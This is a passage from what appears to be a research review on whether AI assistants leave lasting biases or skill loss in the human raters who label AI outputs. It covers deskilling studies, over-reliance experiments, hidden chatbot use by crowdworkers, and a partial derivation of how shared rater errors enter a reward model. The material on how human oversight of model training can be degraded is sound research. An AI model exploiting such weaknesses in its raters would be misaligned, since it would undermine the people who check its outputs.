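Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention of it. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the effect was also small among people it reached, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations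 as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

The two measurements also came after different delays. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas covert arguments might have been weeks old by the time of the survey. The covert effect was 0.099 among people who'd had an opening for such an argument in the last 24 hours, 0.059 among those who'd had one in the last seven days, and 0.034 among everyone. This pattern fits an effect that fades within days, but people who talk about money just before a survey may differ from others in other respects, and Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures as causal. They did not retest the open-conversation group, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have remained after eight weeks.

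The covert effect also did not build up. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no significant change in any week and no clear upward trend. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, by contrast, people's bias grew from block to block. Their participants judged the same kind of array each time and saw the AI's answer to every one, while the voters saw an occasional remark about basic income among conversations on other topics.

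Raters who see an assistant's verdict on every item are more like the participants in the face experiment in this respect. But their assistant usually judges one item at a time and doesn't argue for a general opinion, so it would be a mistake to apply either the 1 point or the 21 points to them. The experiment does suggest that weeks with an assistant are a poor measure of exposure, and that counting how often a rater has seen the assistant make a particular error would be better.

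### A formula for fading

If an effect loses the same proportion of its size in every equal period, it has a half-life, which is the time it takes to shrink by half:

effect after time t = initial effect × (1/2)^(t/h)

Here h is the half-life. With two measurements, we can solve for it:

h = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(initial effect ÷ effect after time t)

Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which gave some of them a positive view and others a balanced one. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Assuming exponential decay, the half-life is 3 × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.168 ÷ 0.101), or about 4.1 weeks. At that rate, an eighth of the effect would remain after about 12 weeks.

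This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the later measurement runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. Even if we treat the first measurement as exact, the half-life could be as short as one week, or the effect might not have faded at all.

The half-life also depends on the comparison group, even though the AI group's beliefs are the same in each calculation. For the misconceptions, the effect of the AI correction has a half-life of about 10 weeks when measured against the unrelated chat (falling from 36.6 points to 20.8) and about 34 weeks when measured against the textbook passage (falling from 9.8 points to 8.2).

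Some effects don't have a single half-life. The influence of random prices fell from 24 cents to about 14 in the first week, which implies a half-life of about nine days. At that rate, less than half a cent would have remained after eight weeks, but the actual figure was 14 cents. A better formula separates the part that fades from the part that stays:

effect after time t = lasting part + (initial effect − lasting part) × (1/2)^(t/h)

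For the prices, the lasting part would be about 12 cents, at least over eight weeks. A study that measured the effect only on the first day and after a week could not have detected this lasting part, because two measurements can't determine three unknown quantities.

Researchers have measured inherited bias only straight after the AI phase, so they don't yet know how quickly it fades. Medical students who had used the AI had an error rate on the critical samples 25 percentage points higher than students who hadn't. That result is consistent with the difference halving every day, which would leave about 3 points after a three-day break, or every four weeks, which would leave about 23. The four-week misinformation study found that unaided accuracy fell, but it didn't measure how long the effect lasts after people stop using AI, because its participants used the chatbot again in every session.

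We can't estimate the half-life from the other experiments either, because it would depend on what the participants had learned. If they came to believe that a sample can be positive with fewer than half its cells dark, the error might last for months, as many corrected misconceptions did. If their threshold only drifted, ordinary practice might correct it within a day. Raters who keep labelling without an answer key might also reinforce the error.

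## Loss of skill, and how it differs from a copied error

An assistant can harm a rater's unaided judgment without making any mistakes. If it takes over part of the work, the rater may lose skill at that part through lack of practice. A copied error is different because the rater has learned a mistake from the assistant and keeps repeating it.

### How to tell them apart

In signal detection terms, lost skill lowers sensitivity, while copying a lenient assistant moves the criterion. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 faulty and 100 sound code changes:

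| | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| After losing skill | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| After copying a lenient assistant | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The overseer now misses 31 faults in either case, so the two causes differ only in how many sound changes the overseer wrongly flags. Loss of skill increases both kinds of error, whereas copying a lenient assistant leads the overseer to wrongly flag fewer sound changes than before.

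Loss of skill is harder to distinguish from a copied error when the assistant was bad at catching only one kind of fault. An overseer who copies that weakness will miss more faults without flagging fewer sound changes, so d' will fall, as it does when skill is lost. The test must then score each kind of fault separately.

Practice should restore a lost skill, but without an answer key it may only reinforce a copied error, so somebody has to point the error out. Majority voting should also work better against the scattered errors that lost skill causes than against an error that many raters have copied.

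### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The main evidence of skill loss in real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the AI was switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

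In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

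This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas for that reason alone. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had hurried.

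The examinations done with the AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%, although randomised trials have found that such systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points on average. The difference from the original rate could be due to chance, and doctors who had lost skill might do worse even with the AI. But a change in patients or workload would also lower the rates both with and without the AI. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest drops, as one would expect if their early rates had been unusually high by chance.

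Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The detection rate counts only what they found, so, like a test made up entirely of faulty code, it can't distinguish reduced sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought their habits might have changed. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors moved their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They regard this as harmful only if nobody maintains the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In a published reply, three of the study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating".

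*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens after the AI is taken away. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and in 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but some of them did few examinations in that phase, and almost none of the gain remained once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

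The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Among experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with a fall in the odds of up to 24%, while the true fall in Poland could have been as small as 11%. The Norwegian measure also excludes small polyps. Those may be the ones the Polish doctors missed, since the number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, raters who switch between aided and unaided work could be more affected than raters who have permanently stopped using the assistant.

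The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a third study, in which Okumura and others followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. The research team included developers of the AI. Neither this study nor the Norwegian one had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

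### Ten to fifteen minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used comparison groups and randomly assigned 1,222 online participants across three experiments. In the first two, people worked on fraction problems, and one group had a chatbot whose instructions already contained each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. After 10 to 15 minutes, the chatbot disappeared without warning and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

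| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this check without knowing any arithmetic. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

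In all three experiments, skipped problems account for about half of the gap and wrong answers for the rest. Skipping reflects a loss of persistence rather than ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. A rater who reacted the same way might choose "tie" more often or stop checking sources, and would look less skilled without having lost any skill.

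The wrong answers may not reflect lost ability either, because the comparison group had just solved a series of problems unaided and the AI group had missed much of that practice. Missed learning meets the definition of a lasting effect, but it is easier to correct than a decayed skill. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

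### Four weeks of news judgments

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, over four weeks, but gave everyone the AI. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, first alone, then with the chatbot, then alone again on new items. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

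From the first session to the last, accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any contact with the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions, and that brief dependence or tiredness explains at least some of the drop.

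Participants had little opportunity to copy the AI's mistakes, because the researchers had removed the items it misclassified when they tested it. But the decline doesn't look like a simple loss of skill either, because both sensitivity and criterion seem to have changed. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points over the four weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. If participants had started out right on 75% of each kind, their sensitivity (d') would have fallen from about 1.3 to 0.6, and their criterion (c) would have risen from 0 to 0.3, making them more reluctant to say "fake".

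Without a comparison group, we can't know how much of the decline the chatbot caused. The fakes in later sessions may have been harder to spot, or people may have grown bored with the task. In either case, a group that judged the same items for four weeks without the chatbot would have shown the same decline.

### The mathematics exam

An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in high-school mathematics is often cited as evidence that AI help harms learning. Some classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to guide students through problems, and some without AI. Minutes later, all students took an exam on similar problems without AI. Compared with practising without AI, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered exam scores by 0.054. The guided version raised practice scores by 0.361 and left exam scores almost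 unchanged (−0.004).

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and got the same estimates, but found the drop in exam scores much less certain than the original analysis suggested. The original researchers had assigned whole classrooms to each kind of help, and students in one classroom share a teacher and lessons, so the 2,848 results come from only 44 independent units. Of the 13 classrooms with the ordinary chatbot, six had teachers who taught no classroom in another group, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. The original method gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the drop, while two methods suited to small numbers of classrooms give 0.112 and 0.104.

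The chatbot may still have done sizeable harm, since the corrected 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.124 to a gain of 0.015. The gains during practice stay significant under every method, but they would have been a poor guide to exam results, since neither group that practised with AI did detectably better on the exam than students who had practised without it.

### Gains that remained

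*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable harm from AI help. The 1,174 participants, adults in Argentina, read a report about a struggling business and wrote to an imaginary boss with a diagnosis and a solution. Half could use an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without the assistant.

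People who had used the assistant did no worse on these questions than people who hadn't. Among participants with less education, access to the assistant raised the follow-up score by 0.171 standard deviations, about a seventh of the 1.242 gain they showed while they had access. For those with more education, the follow-up gain was 0.071 and could be due to chance.

The follow-up asked about the case people had just worked on. The improvement came entirely from an open question about the cause of the business's problem, so some people may have remembered the assistant's diagnosis. That would help an employee whose boss asks about the same case, but a rater needs to judge new answers. Participants could also earn up to about $18 for good work, including on the follow-up, whereas Liu and colleagues paid a fixed amount. The chance to earn more may have discouraged people from giving up.

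Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that, in a study by Lira and others (2025), people's unaided writing improved after they had practised with AI support. A rater might likewise learn from an assistant's critiques how to spot a fault, although writing and judging are different skills.

### Who does the reasoning

These results would fit together if AI help did harm when it replaced people's own thinking and did good when it supported it. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations and 77% for the comparison group. In the business experiment, among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent longer on the task wrote replies of the same quality as those who spent less time, but scored about 0.67 standard deviations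 higher on the follow-up.

But people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have been less interested from the start. In the fraction experiment, people who had the chatbot but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, well above the comparison group. The chatbot can't have taught them anything if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The groups' scores on an easy test beforehand did not differ significantly, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

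The mathematics experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned classrooms to either the ordinary chatbot or the guided version. The guided group scored 0.050 higher on the exam, but this difference is not significant either after the corrections for the small number of classrooms (p = 0.144 and 0.131). An assistant that gives raters evidence or hints plausibly preserves their skill better than one that gives verdicts, but the experiments haven't established this.

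### Feedback and existing skill

Feedback helps only if people receive it on their own attempts. In the fraction experiments, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution. People who submitted the chatbot's answers were seldom wrong, so they would seldom have had their own reasoning corrected. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no feedback, and neither does a rater who approves a false claim when there is no answer key.

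Even feedback may not make people better overall. In Cabitza and Vicente's experiment, medical students who received feedback were later right on 66.3% of all unaided cases, compared with 65.3% for students who received only advice.

It is unclear whether already skilled people have more to lose. The Polish doctors were all experienced, but Norwegian doctors with similar experience showed no clear decline. In Okumura's study, doctors who already found many adenomas got better at working without the AI, while weaker ones stayed much the same. In the business experiment, by contrast, only the less educated participants kept a significant part of their gain.

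Beginners may instead never learn a skill that the assistant performs for them. In colonoscopy, however, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, though the study covered only six doctors. Raters who have an assistant from their first day would have no earlier unaided scores, so finding out what they had failed to learn would require comparing them with raters trained without one.

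## What happens to raters who are given an AI assistant

No published experiment seems to have given raters an AI assistant, taken it away, and compared their later judgments of AI outputs with those of raters who never had one. In experiments, raters often accept an assistant's wrong verdicts while they are using it. A few studies give indirect evidence about what happens afterwards, and there is no sign that raters' unaided accuracy collapses. Working with an assistant could still cause a smaller, lasting error on the kinds of case it got wrong.

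In 2024, Nat McAleese and others at OpenAI described CriticGPT, an early AI assistant for raters that points out bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the results, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

### Ten versions of a fact-checking task

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. The AI assistant checked each sentence 50 times. In each run, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence score was the share of valid runs that reached that verdict.

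The confidence score was a good guide to when the AI was likely to be wrong. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. When raters decided those 280 sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

The researchers then tested whether an assistant could help raters with these difficult sentences, even though it was worse at them than the raters were. They recruited ten groups of online raters, with about 72 people in each and nobody in more than one. One group worked alone, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two opposing cases side by side. All the assisted raters read warnings that the AI could be wrong. The results for three of the groups were:

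| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate that follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

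Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The AI was right somewhat more often than not, so these raters improved slightly overall, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

Three groups of raters showed significant over-reliance on the AI. Two saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict, one with the confidence score and one without. The third saw only the verdict and the confidence score. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse when the AI was wrong, but not significantly, which is weak evidence that showing the verdict alone is safe.

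Search results with selected evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that the quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The raters also had to reach their own conclusions. But the rise from 61.5% to 64.0% when the AI was wrong was not significant, and the group was too small to rule out a drop of a few points.

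The opposing cases caused no over-reliance, but they didn't help either. Overall accuracy was 64.9%. Raters in this group had about twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored much of it.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the over-reliance. Every form of help made raters slower on average. In a follow-up, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI had got wrong. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI when offered the bonus.

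In a further round, raters with evidence-only help decided the 280 difficult sentences by majority vote, which raised the combined accuracy of raters and AI to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again.

Practice also changed which kinds of help were useful. By the third wave of the study, unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, were right on only 70.0%. The AI was no better at these sentences than before, so deferring to it hurt raters' accuracy more as they improved.

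### Checking an answer after seeing it

Evidence may protect raters less if they already know the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

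Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. If GPT-4 makes five claims in support of a wrong answer and four of them are true, a person who checks those four may become more confident in the answer. Later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, showed the same pattern.

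Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. The list may have been a poor test of guided checking, because experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

It is hard to say how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing GPT-4's answer, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to work without it. Some of it may have come from misleading information online about the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Ten other people researched the questions without AI help and were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as the assisted groups.

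The scores of these ten people varied much more, however, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 and 6 in the two assisted groups. Two of the ten did better than all 106 assisted participants, and two did worse than nearly all of them. If everyone had an independent 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. The assisted participants varied no more than that, probably because most of them were following the same answers.

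In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss similar questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's initial answer every time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but this half was right more often on questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

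Neither experiment retested people without the AI. But Recchia and colleagues warn that people who can guess what a model would say may be biased before they see any output. This bias could persist after the assistant is removed, because a rater who has seen its verdicts for weeks can probably predict many of them, and might keep checking the predicted verdict instead of judging the answer afresh. Nobody seems to have tested this.

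### Labels with no right answer

Raters often judge matters on which reasonable people disagree, so they lack the answer key that fact-checkers can compare their work with. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied AI suggestions in such a task with 410 online annotators. Most of them read excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" as a reason for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

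Some annotators worked without AI help, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text that identified the source as AI, or as highlighted options in their form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |

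The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that the people also chose with the share of the people's labels that the model also assigned. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the change in the people's labels. A developer who used the assisted labels as an answer key would greatly overestimate how well the model agrees with people who haven't seen its suggestions.

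The suggestions could also change what a researcher concluded about the conversations. Unaided annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. With GPT-4's text suggestions, they found it in 19, which made it tied for second most common.

This shows a strong influence, but not necessarily a harmful one. Unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, so their majority answer couldn't be treated as the correct one, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have drawn attention to things they had missed. Annotators with suggestions felt they understood the task better. They were no more likely to fail simple comprehension questions, and they didn't work faster. As in the fact-checking study, people don't seem to have accepted everything without reading it.

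Using a different assistant might not restore the variety of human opinion, because raters could still pick up some of the same habits. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, the model's F1 score was also 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions, up from 0.44 against unaided annotators. The two models had an F1 score of 0.62 with each other, higher than either had with the unaided annotators.

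Agreement between raters is a common measure of quality, but it is misleading when the raters have all seen the same suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, make this point in a review of earlier work on labels that people correct rather than write from scratch. They also cite a finding that errors in such labels tend to be more systematic and less random than errors people make alone.

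In an annotation experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took more work. Their attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted their performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. If people learn mainly from the suggestions they accept, two raters with the same assistant may differ considerably in their exposure to lasting bias.

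People don't always accept most of an AI's suggestions. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants labelled posts themselves before seeing the AI's labels, and then changed only about 16% of their decisions. Their final labels still differed from the AI's about half the time. Labelling first may have made them less likely to change their minds, but they had also written the AI's instructions, and some of its labels may have been poor. The study had no set of correct labels to compare against, so it is unclear whether participants were right to keep their own.

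### Unaided accuracy over three waves

Jain and colleagues report some indirect evidence about lasting effects, though they didn't set out to measure them. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. In between, about nine in ten of the second-wave raters had worked with some form of assistant, and others had used the evidence-only version in the further round.

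If working with an assistant severely damaged people's general ability to check facts, we'd expect unaided accuracy to fall, or at least not to rise by 7.6 points. Suppose half of the unaided raters in the third wave had used an assistant before. Then

accuracy of never-assisted raters = pool average + (share previously assisted × accuracy lost)

If earlier assistance had lowered those raters' accuracy by 10 points, the never-assisted half would have needed an accuracy of 87.7% (82.7 + 0.5 × 10) to produce the observed average. That would match the AI's accuracy and exceed that of unaided raters in the first wave by 12.6 points, so a loss that large is unlikely. A loss of 2 points is plausible, because the never-assisted half would have needed only 83.7%.

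Practice could have hidden a loss of that size, because the raters had more experience by the third wave, some of it from fact-checking tasks for other research teams. They can't simply have remembered the right answers, since each person judged only a few dozen of the 1,918 sentences per wave and would seldom have seen the same one twice.

Selection may also have contributed. People who are good at a task or enjoy it are more likely to come back, so the average can rise even if nobody improves. Jain and colleagues note that the raters in the third wave were better than those in earlier waves, but they don't separate returning raters from new ones, or people who had used an assistant from people who hadn't. Without a group that practised as often without help, we can't tell whether the assistants slowed the raters' improvement, sped it up or made no difference.

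An inherited bias would be even harder to detect. The AI was wrong on only 12.3% of the sentences. If people who had used the AI later had an error rate 20 percentage points higher on those sentences and no higher on the rest, their overall accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points. If these people made up half of the pool, the pool's average accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, far less than the rise between the waves.

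The difficult sentences are more informative, because the AI was wrong on about 40% of them. Unaided accuracy on these rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third. Accuracy on the AI's mistakes could have fallen only if accuracy on the other difficult sentences rose by more than 11 points. This is some evidence against a strong inherited bias across the whole pool, but the raters who had seen wrong verdicts could still have one. Many of the assisted raters had seen evidence but no verdicts, and most had judged only a few dozen sentences with help.

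Majority votes could provide another clue, since they remove much of the random error and leave the errors that raters share. In the third wave, the unaided majority was right 85.8% of the time. For the first wave, Jain and colleagues report 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. If the appendix figure is the right one for comparison, individual raters improved by 7.6 points while the majority improved by only about 1, which would suggest that practice removed mostly random errors and left the shared ones. Those shared errors may not have come from the assistant, because some sentences mislead both people and AI.

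### Annotators who lost their AI

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct test. It studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. One group of 26 worked without AI throughout. A second group had a "restrained" AI that marked only faces detected with high confidence, and a third had a "zealous" AI that also marked doubtful ones. After 24 videos, which took two to three weeks, everyone labelled another 12 without AI.

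Unlike the fact-checking study, this one included a group that did the same amount of work without ever having assistance. It also used professionals on a realistic task, and the unaided phase involved hours of work. The annotators weren't strictly raters, because they labelled videos rather than a model's answers, but the assisted groups did spend the first phase correcting an AI's output.

Both assisted groups were faster and more accurate than the unassisted group while they had the AI. Annotating a 30-second video took an average of 1.05 hours without AI, 0.91 hours with the restrained AI and 0.73 hours with the zealous one. After the AI was removed, annotators who had used the restrained AI were slower than the never-assisted group on hard videos, which had three or more faces to track at once. Most of the difference came from less experienced annotators. Annotators who had used the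 zealous AI were about as fast as the never-assisted group, but some of them, again mainly novices, missed more faces on hard videos.

Lack of practice doesn't easily explain the slower work. Annotators with the restrained AI drew the faces it missed, while those with the zealous AI mostly deleted wrong boxes. If drawing less had made people slower, the zealous group should have slowed down more. Perhaps the restrained group responded to losing the AI's help by taking longer, and the zealous group by accepting more misses, but the results don't establish this.

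The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers balanced them for experience but didn't test everyone unaided beforehand. The restrained group contained 14 novices and the never-assisted group 11, and the slowdown appeared in only one of several comparisons. Xu and colleagues call it a negative training effect, which reasonably describes the result but doesn't identify a cause. Testing whether annotators had inherited the AI's bias would require checking whether they later missed the same kinds of face the AI had missed.

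The four-week study of news judgments offers weak evidence that the style of help affects what people learn. Rani and colleagues found that people were better at spotting fakes before their AI sessions if the chatbot tended to ask them guiding questions (r = 0.46), and worse if it gave away the answer at the start (r = −0.31). But the chatbot adapted to what people said, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. The researchers also examined about 20 features of the conversations, and some would correlate with accuracy by chance.

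### Assistants that nobody provided

Some raters use an AI assistant without their employer's knowledge. Crowdworkers can paste a task into a chatbot, and estimates of how many do so vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes, pasted text and browser tab switches during a short privacy survey in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific as probable chatbot users, compared with 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

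Each figure comes from only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot. They found no sign of AI use among another 50 people on Prolific who were asked not to use it, but the drop from four people to none could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but also lowered the quality of the answers.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, more than half of them to evaluate model outputs. Forty-four had seen answers that they believed came from a chatbot. The true number affected may be higher, because researchers with more crowdsourcing experience were more likely to report such answers, and some may never have looked for them. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without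 marking them.

The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. A preference label has no writing style, so a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then selects that answer leaves less evidence than someone who pastes in a paragraph. But people may be more tempted to use chatbots for surveys and writing tasks than for a quick comparison. We can't infer from these figures how common the practice is among raters who work for AI developers, especially where the developer trains and supervises them.

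Hidden chatbot use might account for part of the improvement in the fact-checking study, where unaided raters came from Prolific and could research sentences online. It would explain the whole rise only if raters copied a chatbot's verdict in about 60% of their third-wave judgments, assuming that nobody used a chatbot in the first wave and that chatbots were as accurate as the study's own AI. At the 8% rate from the privacy survey, copying would add only about one point.

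Hidden use also makes lasting effects harder to detect, because some people in the supposedly unaided comparison group may have picked up an AI's errors. Suppose working with an assistant raises raters' later rate of a certain error by 10 percentage points. If 30% of the comparison group have secretly used a similar chatbot and suffered the same effect, the measured difference will be only 7 points.

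## How a shared error among raters enters the reward model

If raters carry an assistant's error into their labels, the error can change the reward model and, in turn, the trained model's answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe these steps in their hypothesis about stressed raters, using illustrative rather than measured numbers. Applying the hypothesis to raters who have worked with AI is an inference, but the mathematics depends only on how far the labels shift, whatever the cause.

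Suppose a rater compares two answers to the same question. One is accurate but plain, and the other is better written but cites an invented source. Suppose also that raters who have never used a reference checker that misses invented sources split evenly between the two answers, while raters who now miss them too after using it choose the better-written answer 75% of the time.

### From labels to rewards

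Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' rewards (r) into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training works backwards from the labels. If a share p of raters chose A, the rewards that fit best satisfy

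r_A − r_B = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The right-hand side is called the log-odds of p. Let A be the answer with the invented source, p₀ the share of unaffected raters who choose it, f the share of labels that come from affected raters, and δ the shift in those raters' choices. The reward model then learns from a mixture:

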